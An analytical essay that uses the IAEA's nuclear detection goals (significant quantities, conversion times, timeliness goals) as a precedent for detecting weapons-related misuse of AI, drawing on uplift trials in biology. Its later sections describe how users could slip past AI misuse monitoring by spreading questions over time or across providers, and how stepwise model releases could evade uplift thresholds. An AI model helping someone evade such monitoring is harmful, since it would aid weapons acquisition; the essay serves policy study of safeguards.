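# IAEA detection goals as a precedent for detecting weapons-related misuse of AI

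## What nuclear safeguards promise, and what AI misuse safeguards do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments do not turn material from civilian nuclear programmes into weapons. These checks are called nuclear safeguards, and the agency plans them around four numbers: an amount of material, a time, a probability of detection and a probability of false alarm. Companies that offer artificial intelligence (AI) systems face a problem with some of the same features, because an answer about biology, chemistry or computing that helps a student may also help somebody build a weapon. Their measures against harmful use are called misuse safeguards. Whether the nuclear numbers offer a model for these measures depends first on what each kind of safeguard is for.

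### The bargain and the inspector

Most nuclear safeguards rest on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The *IAEA Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) summarises its terms. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them. All other members promise not to make or acquire them, and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. In exchange, they keep the right to use civilian nuclear energy and trade in the equipment for it. Every member also promises to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

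A government benefits from being inspected because it can show its neighbours and suppliers that it is keeping its word. The IAEA describes itself in an information booklet as an "objective international auditor", which is a fair comparison.

The treaty left the working rules to the agency. Nearly fifty member states took part in the committee that wrote them, which met 82 times between June 1970 and March 1971, according to *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020). The IAEA published the result in 1972 as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required*, which specialists call by its document number, INFCIRC/153. It is a template from which each state negotiates its own agreement, and it is not binding by itself.

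Under such an agreement, an inspector's work is largely bookkeeping. The state divides its plants into zones where it can measure the material entering and leaving, keeps accounts for each zone, and reports them to the IAEA. According to the IAEA's Bulletin in 1980, inspectors check these accounts against the plant by examining records, measuring material with their own instruments, taking samples, and installing seals and cameras so that any movement between visits leaves a trace. The difference between the recorded amount and the amount physically present is called "material unaccounted for". Plants that handle powders, liquids or gases usually show some difference, because every measurement has some error.

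Inspectors look for anomalies and are not expected to catch an operator carrying plutonium out of the door. In *Aims, Limitations, Achievements*, a booklet for general readers, the IAEA (1983) reported almost 1,700 inspections at about 500 facilities during 1982. Such inspections find many anomalies every year, most of them minor, with causes such as printing errors and failed instruments.

The inspectors also work within limits that governments negotiated. Routine inspections cover only agreed points in a plant, a state may object to a particular inspector, and the agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs. The agency is also short of money. The US Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* lists about 270 inspectors and a verification budget of about 148 million euros for 2020, and compares that budget with the more than 5 billion dollars a year that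 New York City spends on its police.

### Paragraph 28 and its four numbers

Under paragraph 28 of INFCIRC/153, safeguards should achieve "timely detection" when a state diverts "significant quantities" of nuclear material, whether it wants them for nuclear explosives or "for purposes unknown". They should also deter states from trying, through "the risk of early detection". Diversion means removing material from its declared peaceful use.

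Carlson and colleagues explain that the words about unknown purposes relieve the agency of having to prove that missing material went into a bomb, which it could hardly ever do. If the agency has investigated properly, the state has no reasonable explanation and a weapons purpose is plausible, the case should go to the IAEA's Board of Governors, the body of member states that rules on compliance. The last part of the paragraph adds a second purpose, deterrence. Inspections may succeed without ever finding a diversion, if a government considering one expects the agency to find it and leaves the material alone.

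Paragraph 28 is in the procedural part of INFCIRC/153. The basic undertaking, in paragraph 1, covers all nuclear material in peaceful use, with no minimum amount. In a later Bulletin article, the IAEA acknowledged a complaint that timely detection and deterrence had come to look like the overriding objectives, at the expense of that undertaking. A state that diverts half of a "significant quantity" has still broken its undertaking, because the threshold only governs what the agency plans to find.

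Paragraph 28 contains no figures, and inspectors need a more precise definition of "timely" to plan their visits. The agency began making the objective more precise in the late 1970s. *Studies of Technical Criteria for the Application of IAEA Safeguards* (Shea, Tolchenkov and Hough, 1978) describes a system of technical criteria then under development. Much of the advice came from the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of external consultants. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, SAGSI identified four terms that needed numerical values and submitted its estimates in 1977. The agency presented the resulting goals to the Board in its implementation report for that year.

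Three of the four numbers are based on words in paragraph 28. "Significant quantities" became the significant quantity, such as 8 kg of plutonium. "Timely" became a detection time, which runs from weeks to about a year depending on the material. The "risk" of detection became a detection probability, which the agency sets at 90 to 95%. The fourth number, a false-alarm probability of under 5%, has no basis in the paragraph's wording, but an inspectorate that accuses governments has to consider how often it would do so wrongly. Even the detection probability required interpretation. The IAEA conceded in 1980 that neither of its two basic safeguards documents specifically mentions a degree of certainty, and that it had interpreted them as implying one.

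These four figures are the detection goals. The IAEA booklet calls them provisional and "not rigid requirements", and adds that nobody can deduce them from physics or engineering alone, because the choice also depends on policy. The agency derives a separate inspection goal for each facility from these general goals. That goal may be tighter or looser depending on how well the material there can be measured and what the agency can reasonably ask of the operator. Although the general goals were provisional, the US Department of Energy still lists the same significant quantities for plutonium and uranium more than forty years later.

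The IAEA's detection goals allow for some chance of missing a diversion. "No system is able to detect diversion with 100% certainty," the agency wrote in 1983. Part of the reason is technical. Inspectors check random samples of the material, and at large plants that process it in bulk, the measurement error can exceed a significant quantity. The agency also judged that trying to counter very hypothetical diversion schemes would require inspections that states would not tolerate. It therefore aims for a probability high enough to deter a government from diverting material and to give other governments reasonable assurance.

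The idea predates 1983. When the leaders of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada first called for safeguards in November 1945, they declared in the same document that no such system could by itself guarantee against a nation "bent on aggression". The detection goals added a figure for how far safeguards fall short of a guarantee.

The IAEA was also defending itself in the 1983 booklet. Israel had bombed an Iraqi nuclear research centre two years earlier, critics had questioned the value of inspections, and the agency replied that Iraq had been abiding by its safeguards obligations. In 1991 the IAEA uncovered a covert Iraqi weapons programme. This history is a reason to give the booklet's admissions more weight than its reassurances.

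### The layers of AI misuse safeguards

The AI systems discussed here are mainly large language models, programs that are trained on vast amounts of text and can answer questions and carry out tasks. A company that runs such a model on its own computers and gives users access over the internet can intervene at several points.

Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon. The same network produces both the refusals and the answers, so refusal is a learned tendency that nobody can inspect the way they could a written rule.

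Many providers add classifiers, which are separate programs, often smaller models, that read the request, the answer or both and estimate how likely they are to belong to a forbidden category. The system withholds the answer if this estimate is above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold stops more harmful answers but also more harmless ones, so the provider has to balance the two.

Monitoring works at the level of the account. Software flags suspicious conversations, often after the user has received the answers, and staff review some of them. Reviewers can look across weeks of use for a pattern that no single message would reveal. If the suspicion holds up, the provider may warn the user, restrict or ban the account, and in grave cases inform the authorities.

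Access checks come before these other safeguards. A provider may ask customers to prove their identity, or may reserve its most capable or least restricted models for people it has vetted, such as vaccine researchers who need answers that a classifier would otherwise block.

### Detection and prevention

The IAEA documents do not mention AI, so any match between these layers and nuclear measures has to be inferred from how each works. This is harder because "safeguards" means different things in the two fields.

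The IAEA has "no means of physically preventing" a state from breaking its agreement. It can verify and report, and the Board can call for a remedy, curtail the agency's assistance and take the matter to the UN Security Council. The IAEA designs its seals and cameras to show afterwards that somebody moved the material, without adding any physical restriction on access to it. Stopping a thief is the job of the state, which has guards, criminal law and, if need be, armed force, under a separate system called physical protection.

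Refusals and classifiers that withhold answers are closer to physical protection than to IAEA inspection. Access checks resemble export controls, under which a supplier decides who may receive sensitive equipment. Account monitoring followed by enforcement is the counterpart of inspection. The provider is in one respect stronger than the IAEA, because it can close an account on its own authority, while the agency must leave serious penalties to governments.

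The same detection rate gives different results for a barrier and a monitor. If a person makes ten harmful requests, and a system has an independent 90% chance of recognising each one, a barrier must stop all ten, and its chance of doing so is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A monitor needs to recognise only one request to draw attention to the account, and its chance of missing all ten is one in ten billion. Real outcomes are not independent, because a system that fails to recognise one request will probably fail on similar ones. If the outcomes were perfectly correlated, the barrier and the monitor would each have a 90% chance of success. Real cases lie between full independence and perfect correlation, where the same classifier is more likely to succeed as a monitor than as a barrier.

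But detection by a monitor is less useful, because the user may already have the answer by the time a reviewer reads the flag, and banning the user doesn't undo that. Nuclear detection is useful because a state that has diverted material still needs time to make a weapon from it, and other governments can act during that time. Monitoring an AI system helps to the extent that there is a similar delay, for instance when the user still needs much more help. Blocking an answer works without such a delay, but if the user faces no consequences, the block alone gives them little reason not to try again.

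The other large difference is who is inspected. An IAEA inspector deals with a government that has signed an agreement, declared its material and usually wants to keep buying fuel and equipment from abroad. An AI provider may have many millions of individual users, few of whom have negotiated anything, and the rare dangerous user may have little that the provider can take away.

Nuclear policy treats governments differently from thieves and terrorists. The IAEA explains that its safeguards system is mainly meant to verify that governments are not acquiring weapons, whereas theft and terrorism call for physical protection, under which a much smaller amount of material may count as significant. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* argues that timely warning, as it applies to states, does not carry over directly to terrorist groups. AI monitoring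 therefore applies the method that nuclear policy uses on governments to the kind of people against whom nuclear policy relies mainly on physical protection.

The comparison is still useful, because a single nuclear weapon is also catastrophic, and the IAEA's detection goal allows a 5 to 10% chance of missing enough plutonium to make one. The IAEA could accept that chance partly because inspection was one of several barriers, and partly because the inspected state had a lot to lose. AI providers also have several barriers, but much less leverage over the people who might misuse their models. It is therefore an open question whether they can accept an explicit detection goal that falls short of certainty, when one successful misuse may be catastrophic.

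## The amount that counts: significant quantities and AI uplift

Inspectors who cannot check everything need to know how much missing material would be serious. The IAEA uses the significant quantity (SQ), which its glossary defines as roughly the amount of material from which the making of a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". The agency does not have to show that a state could build a bomb from this amount.

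### How much plutonium, how much uranium

The amount depends on the material. A state can make direct-use material, such as plutonium or high-enriched uranium, into a nuclear explosive without first enriching it or irradiating it in a reactor. High-enriched uranium is at least 20% U-235, an isotope that makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. Indirect-use material, such as the low-enriched uranium that fuels most power reactors, needs one of those steps first.

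| Material | Category | Significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Direct use | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | Direct use | 8 kg |
| High-enriched uranium | Direct use | 25 kg of U-235 |
| Low-enriched, natural and depleted uranium | Indirect use | 75 kg of U-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) |
| Thorium | Indirect use | 20 tonnes |

Equal amounts of U-235 can differ in their usefulness for weapons, even within one row. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Thomas Cochran calculated that 375 kg of uranium at 20% enrichment, which contains 75 kg of U-235, would yield 79 to 80 kg of weapons-grade uranium. One SQ at the top of the low-enriched range would therefore yield about three SQs of high-enriched uranium. Natural uranium containing the same 75 kg of U-235 would yield less, because enrichment would leave a larger share of the U-235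 in the waste.

For the direct-use amounts, the IAEA cited a 1967 United Nations report on the effects of nuclear weapons. These amounts include material that a manufacturer would unavoidably lose during production, so an SQ is larger than a critical mass, the smallest amount that will sustain an explosive chain reaction. An SQ is also not the least material from which anyone could build a bomb, although Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that people often describe it that way. The agency conceded in 1983 that the nuclear powers have techniques for building weapons with significantly less, and set these aside as special cases.

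### The dispute over the values

Critics think the special cases should count. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental organisation, published its own estimates in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (Cochran and Paine, 1995). It argued that the IAEA should cut its direct-use values to about an eighth, to roughly 1 kg of plutonium or 3 kg of high-enriched uranium.

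The NRDC estimates that a weapon needs 1 to 6 kg of plutonium, depending on the size of the explosion and the skill of the builder. The IAEA's figure is 8 kg. Manufacturing losses could explain the gap between 6 and 8 kg, but hardly the gap between 1 and 8. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the builder's skill. The IAEA's value suits a state making a fairly crude first weapon, while the NRDC's proposal suits a state with advanced designs.

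The US Department of Energy lists the IAEA's significant quantity (SQ) of 8 kg of plutonium when it describes international safeguards, but uses 4 kg for its own purposes. Moore attributes the difference to different assumptions about the adversary. He explains that the IAEA is unlikely to adopt the lower figure because halving the SQ would require it to inspect about twice as often, and its member states, which already underfund it, would have to pay. Moore accepts that the present values may allow a state to take enough material for a weapon without being detected.

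Cost explains why the values have survived, but it does not show that they are correct. At some plants, however, a lower value would achieve little even with unlimited money. Cochran considers a small reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, handling 80 tonnes of fuel a year. The fuel contains about 800 kg of plutonium, and the books typically differ from the measurements by 0.5 to 1%, or 4 to 8 kg, which is up to one SQ today. If the SQ were 1 kg, the same uncertainty would be four to eight SQs, and the IAEA would have a goal its accountants could not meet. In 1983 the agency held that setting technically unachievable targets would be unreasonable.

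### Many small diversions

The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state removes an SQ in a single action, from protracted diversion, in which it removes small amounts that add up to an SQ over an accounting period. Inspectors look for abrupt diversion with checks during the year, at intervals that depend on how fast a state could turn the material into a weapon. They rely mainly on the accounts to detect protracted diversion. If a plant loses a little plutonium every week, inspectors will find the combined shortfall when they draw up the balance.

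Inspectors can detect the loss of much less than an SQ when the material comes in solid pieces. At a typical research reactor, they aim to notice one missing fuel assembly, which normally contains no more than 400 grams of high-enriched uranium. At plants that process powders or gases, the goal may have to be more than one SQ. The IAEA reported in 1983 that it had set the inspection goal as high as five SQs at a few plants handling low-enriched uranium. It pointed out that a state would still have to enrich the diverted uranium or irradiate it in a reactor, which would give inspectors more chances to detect the diversion, and that they might still detect a single missing SQ, though with lower probability.

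The agency is more openly exposed to diversion across many facilities, which it calls partitioning. A state with a large nuclear industry could in theory take less than an SQ from each of many plants and combine the material. One of the NRDC's objections was that the IAEA applies the SQ to each accounting area separately. The IAEA replied to this sort of worry that partitioning would be unattractive and risky because it would involve different types of material and the cooperation of many operators and their staff. It also said that governments would not tolerate the inspections needed to counter it. This argument is reasonable as far as it goes, because although a government can order many plants to cheat, each additional plant adds people who might talk and accounts that might not balance.

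### Thresholds for AI models

AI developers already use thresholds based on what a model can do. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Its CB-2 threshold covers help with novel weapons that could do far more damage. OpenAI assigns a "High" biological level to models that could meaningfully help novices create a known threat. Developers commit to stronger safeguards for models that reach such levels.

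These definitions have "significantly" or "meaningful" where the IAEA has 8 kg. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, observe that developers share the principle of thresholds but differ substantially in how they apply and test them. The researchers, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, tried to turn the common wording into something measurable. Their test has three parts:

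- The participants are people with a little relevant training. For biology, this means at least one completed college course but no completed degree in the field.
- The participants plan an attack meant to cause at least 100 casualties, covering the main steps from obtaining materials to delivery.
- Some of them use an AI model and others only public tools such as a search engine. Experts then grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them.

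One criterion requires that the model's help lead to success across users "with a given frequency". The definition doesn't specify this frequency, which it would have to do to provide a number comparable to 8 kg. When Gupta and colleagues ran the test on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plans, the experts sometimes rated the AI-assisted instructions as equal to an expert's, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

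A capability threshold also has a different function from an SQ and is closer to what the IAEA calls the starting point of safeguards. The agency's full procedures begin when uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, so they don't cover ore. From then on the state has to account for the material, and inspectors use the SQ separately to decide how large a loss they must be able to detect. AI developers have a rule for when to begin safeguarding a model, but no agreed figure for how much help to one user would count as a serious loss.

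### What the uplift trials measured

The obvious candidate for such a figure is uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that comes from AI help, compared with other available sources. Test scores alone cannot measure it. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but it was still unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work.

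Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody gave them written procedures or taught them the techniques. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

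The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people succeeded, they estimate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

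Other measures were more favourable to AI. In the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. AI users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement for a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison, but it suggests some benefit.

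The models are now old. Participants began with systems such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. They also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a large uplift on work done at a computer. Novices answered difficult biology questions, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI did better than the experts. The models were from roughly the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, so similar AI help can produce a fourfold uplift on one measure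 and no detectable uplift on another. A threshold for uplift would therefore mean little unless it specified the task.

A threshold for AI uplift would also have to settle the burden of proof. Gupta and colleagues call uplift material only if someone has shown that it is statistically significant and large enough to matter. The laboratory trial did not establish uplift by that standard. The IAEA, however, defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be excluded. A developer that borrowed this approach would have to take into account the possibility, which the trial did not rule out, that AI raises a novice's chance of completing the central tasks from 6.6% to about 17%.

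This choice is especially important for small studies, because they will rarely demonstrate uplift or rule it out. The AI developer Reflection ran a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus but did no laboratory work. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the small sample and an outlier allowed only the conclusion that neither its own model nor the existing model Kimi K3 offers novices material uplift. But a small sample with an outlier is a reason to draw no conclusion, including that the models offer no material uplift.

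Even a precise uplift figure would need a link to harm. The significant quantity has one, since 8 kg of plutonium corresponds to one possible weapon. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the laboratory trial showed a fivefold uplift. This is the kind of link an uplift figure needs, but it rests on opinion, and experts and forecasters had expected 27% of the trial's AI group to complete the central tasks, about five times the actual share.

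### Scarce material and copyable information

Some critics would reject the search for a unit. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no counterpart to plutonium or enriched uranium, because people can copy and share technical knowledge indefinitely. The article mainly opposes proposals for an international agency to control the spread of AI between countries, but its point about knowledge applies at least as strongly to harmful answers.

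If somebody takes 8 kg of plutonium from a store, the store is 8 kg short, and an inspector can discover this without having seen the theft. An AI system loses nothing when it answers a question, so its provider has no inventory to check and can only search its records of what the system gave out. Those records can be exact, unlike a reprocessing plant's measurements of its plutonium, but they do not establish how dangerous the text is. The IAEA explained in 1983 that international safeguards had begun with nuclear materials partly because most of them, unlike explosives, poison gases or bacteria, are easy to detect and measure accurately.

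*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) extends the objection to the models themselves. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, whereas a test of an AI model can reveal a capability but cannot prove that the model lacks one. A model may appear to be below a threshold only because its testers were unskilled. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so a trial with novices can miss much of what a model can do.

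Information also does not add up the way kilograms do. Two thefts of 4 kg of plutonium make one SQ. Giving someone the same answer twice helps them no more than giving it once, while two answers that complete each other may help much more than either alone. The volume of AI output would therefore be a poor counterpart to the mass of plutonium. In the laboratory trial, participants' use of AI ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). Heavier users were not significantly more successful at the cell task, the only one for which the researchers tested this.

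A provider that reviews an account's whole history is doing something similar to the IAEA's search for protracted diversion, in which a state takes small amounts of material over time. But the provider has to judge how the pieces fit together and cannot add them up. Partitioning is also harder for a provider to dismiss than for the IAEA. The agency tolerates some risk of it because a state would need the staff of many plants to cooperate, but a person who spreads questions over time or over several providers needs no accomplices.

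How much an answer helps also depends on who receives it. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. The IAEA faced a milder version of this problem with nuclear material. It acknowledged that the loss of one SQ could be militarily important in one country and hardly matter in another, so its inspection rules assumed that any state might have the skills and equipment to convert diverted material into a weapon. AI developers cannot solve their problem by assuming that every user is an expert, because a full expert may need little help from AI. The user who gains most probably has a level of skill between a novice's and an expert's, but the laboratory trial tested novices.

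### A conventional unit for AI

The SQ has enough of these weaknesses itself to cast doubt on the critics' conclusion. Its value depends on assumptions about who is building the weapon, experts disagree about it by a factor of eight, and it treats uranium the same even when its usefulness for weapons differs greatly. It is still useful because it is public and the same for everyone. Inspectors in different countries can plan to detect the loss of the same amount of material, and critics of the SQ such as Cochran can calculate what the choice of number implies. A unit for AI uplift could be just as much a convention, provided that different people applying it to the same case would usually agree.

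Such a unit would probably be a reference case rather than a quantity. For example, providers could agree to call a set of answers significant if independent experts judged that it would get a person with one or two university biology courses past an essential step that the person could not have passed using public sources. Providers could then assemble test cases of this kind and measure how many their monitoring finds. Disagreement between the experts would take the place of measurement error, and providers could report it in the same way.

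They would also have to fix the date of the public sources. Reflection compared its model with Kimi K3, which is a sensible way to measure what one further release adds. But if every developer compares its new model with the best one already available, each increase in uplift may be too small to count while the total keeps growing. This is the AI equivalent of protracted diversion, and it has a similar remedy, which is to compare each new model with a fixed starting point as well as with the previous best model.

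AI Frontiers raises another difficulty, which is that the value of AI is continuous, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not. The mass of plutonium is also continuous, and the IAEA sets a threshold because it needs one for planning. But below some smaller mass no explosion is physically possible, and no similar minimum is known for advice. An AI threshold would therefore be more arbitrary than the SQ, and a case just below it could still be dangerous. A provider could reasonably use the threshold to plan and test its monitoring, but not to justify ignoring everything below it.

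## The time available: conversion times and detection deadlines

A government that has diverted a significant quantity (SQ) of nuclear material still has to turn it into metal parts before it has a weapon. The IAEA therefore plans its inspections around an estimate of how long that work would take.

### How long it takes to make the parts

The agency calls this estimate the conversion time. It depends mainly on the form of the material, because a state that starts with metal can skip most of the chemistry. The IAEA's 2022 glossary gives the same conversion times as the *Safeguards Glossary* (2001). The older edition also lists the timeliness goals, which are the target times within which inspectors should detect an abrupt diversion.

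| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or high-enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Compounds, unirradiated mixtures and scrap containing plutonium or high-enriched uranium | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or high-enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched, natural and depleted uranium; thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

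In the second row, pure compounds tend towards one week, and mixtures and scrap towards three.

For these estimates, the IAEA pessimistically assumes that the state has already built every facility it needs, tested the processes on dummy parts, and made, assembled and tested all the non-nuclear components, so that it lacks only the nuclear material. Most countries would need much longer, but inspectors who check the accounts of a fuel plant cannot tell what the government has built elsewhere. The agency also leaves out the time to transport the material and assemble the weapon, so even such a well-prepared state would need slightly longer than the conversion time.

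The shortest estimate has some historical support. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Thomas Cochran concluded from production and shipping dates that in 1945 the Los Alamos laboratory took nine days or less to finish the last of the uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb. The non-nuclear parts were ready beforehand, as the IAEA assumes they would be.

### From conversion times to inspection schedules

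In the late 1970s, the IAEA's outside advisers recommended that detection should take about as long as conversion. The IAEA said in 1983 that it took this to mean one to three times as long. If a state could convert metal in ten days, inspectors might therefore have up to 30 days to notice the loss, which matches the one-month goal in the 2001 glossary. For irradiated fuel and low-enriched uranium, the goals equal the longest conversion time in each material's range.

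The goal for the most dangerous material used to be stricter. In 1983 the IAEA reported that it aimed to detect a diversion of plutonium or high-enriched uranium within two to three weeks.

The timeliness goals determine how often inspectors visit. A one-month goal means roughly twelve checks a year for a store of separated plutonium, compared with four for used reactor fuel and one for low-enriched uranium. The gap between checks cannot be longer than the goal, because a state that knows the schedule could remove material the day after a visit. Under the *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA fully attains its goal for a facility only if inspectors have also resolved, in time, every anomaly involving an SQ or more.

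The IAEA may allow itself more time in a country where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities, because such a country is less likely to have the secret facilities assumed in the conversion times. At light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor, routine inspections can then fall from four a year to one, according to *IAEA Inspections and Safeguards* (Sokolski, 2025). Henry Sokolski directs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a US organisation that has long criticised the agency's goals as too lenient.

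The 2022 glossary redefines "detection time", which in 2001 meant the longest delay the IAEA would accept between a diversion and its discovery. It now means an estimate of the time available to detect a step in an acquisition path, which is a sequence of steps by which a state could obtain one SQ in metal form. In the IAEA's example, a state diverts used fuel, secretly separates the plutonium at a declared plant, and makes it into metal at a hidden site. Inspectors could detect any of these steps, but other governments would have less time to respond if inspectors detected only the last.

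The chapter that defined the timeliness goals in 2001 no longer has an entry for them. The agency still uses conversion times to set detection requirements in its older, standard checks for each type of facility. In the plans it now writes for individual states, it can set targets such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one SQ within a given period.

The IAEA moved to individual plans partly because of money. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, writes that the old goals were clear but applied to hundreds of very low-risk facilities, and that the agency could not afford to meet them everywhere. Outsiders can now see less of how the agency performs. FDD (2017), a US policy institute, noted that internal guidelines still required minimum timeliness goals but that the IAEA's annual safeguards report no longer gave the results.

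One month remains the normal interval for verifying high-enriched uranium, including Iran's stock. The IAEA estimates that Iran held about 441 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. That would be enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. When the agency reported to its members in November 2026, inspectors had been unable to verify the stock for about 17 months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

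Without access, the IAEA cannot conclude that Iran has not diverted any enriched uranium, though the lack of access does not show that it has. The agency had already lost its unbroken record of the stock by November 2025, and Ynet's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says* explains that rebuilding a complete record will be long and difficult. A late inspection may therefore reveal less than one done on time.

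### Too late for diplomacy

Cochran accepted the conversion time of 7 to 10 days for metal but found it "puzzling" that the timeliness goal was a month. A state could finish the weapon parts about three weeks before the IAEA's deadline for detecting that the material was missing. Actual inspections were even less frequent than the goals required, because the agency was short of resources and member countries resisted. He recommended setting each goal at the lower end of the conversion time range.

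His other objection is that both the conversion time and the goal are far too short for diplomacy, and more frequent inspections would not remove it. Even if inspectors discovered the loss on the first day, a week or so would not be enough for IAEA staff to write a report, for the Board of Governors to refer the matter to the UN Security Council, and for governments to put pressure on the state.

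The Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, about 15 months after inspectors lost access to the main sites, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports. Governments would have to act dozens of times faster to respond within ten days, though Iran is a poor guide to how fast they could act in an emergency because two wars and a long political dispute complicated the case.

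The conversion times for used fuel and low-enriched uranium may also be too long. A country with a reprocessing plant could take plutonium the plant has already separated, so Cochran would apply the one-to-three-week estimate there instead of the one to three months for used fuel. A small hidden enrichment plant could reduce the time for low-enriched uranium to weeks or months. He concluded that states without nuclear weapons should not be allowed to have enrichment plants, reprocessing plants of any substantial size, or an SQ of separated plutonium or high-enriched uranium.

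Gilinsky and Sokolski, in *Is the IAEA's Safeguards Strategic Plan Sufficient?*, proposed reserving the word "safeguarding" for cases in which the IAEA can detect a diversion early enough for others to prevent a bomb, and using "monitoring" where it would detect the diversion too late. Under these definitions, the agency would still inspect reprocessing and enrichment plants, but it would call this monitoring and would not claim that it could give timely warning.

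In 1983, before Cochran's paper, the IAEA explained why it could not inspect more often. To measure everything in a plant that processes powders or liquids, the operator must stop production and clean out the equipment, which often takes longer than the 7 to 10 days in which a state could convert metal. An inventory every 7 to 10 days would therefore leave no time for production. The agency thought four complete inventories a year was the practical maximum, and that most operators would be reluctant to accept more than one or two.

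Between inventories, inspectors seal material that is not in use, film storage ponds, and measure part of the stock without stopping the plant. At some larger plants, the IAEA keeps inspectors on site continuously. It was also studying "near-real-time" accountancy, which uses a plant's own instruments to take frequent partial inventories.

These methods help only if somebody examines the results in time. Sokolski cites an internal IAEA audit from 2005, which found that cameras had stopped working for more than 30 hours on 12 occasions in six years. The agency learned of these failures only when inspectors collected the recordings, which they were required to do every 90 days. Someone who diverted plutonium metal could have made it into finished weapon parts long before then.

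The IAEA also considered an abrupt diversion unlikely, because a state would know that the next inventory would reveal it and could instead withdraw legally from the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice. A state that took small amounts over a long period would need so much time to accumulate an SQ that inspectors would not have to detect each removal quickly.

The point about gradual diversion is sound, but the one about legal withdrawal is weaker. A state in a hurry would want to avoid giving three months' public notice, and the prospect of detection at the next inventory is little deterrent if the weapon will be ready first. The practical argument explains why the IAEA could not promise faster detection, but it does not make slow detection more useful. The agency itself expected more countries to become capable of abrupt diversion, and accepted that it might need continuous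 inspection at the most sensitive sites.

### From a harmful answer to a response

For an AI provider, the equivalent period begins when a user receives a harmful answer. Software must then flag the conversation, a person may have to review it, and the provider has to close the account or contact the police. Meanwhile, the user still has to acquire materials, produce the weapon and use it. By analogy with the nuclear method, the warning time is a subtraction:

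warning time = time the user still needs − (time to flag + time to review + time to respond)

If the result is negative, the response comes too late to prevent the attack.

The time a user still needs is hard to estimate. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, so few novices completed the central tasks in eight weeks that most would need longer, if they succeeded at all. This is only a rough indication, because the trial was not designed to measure how long an attack would take. Somebody with more training could be faster.

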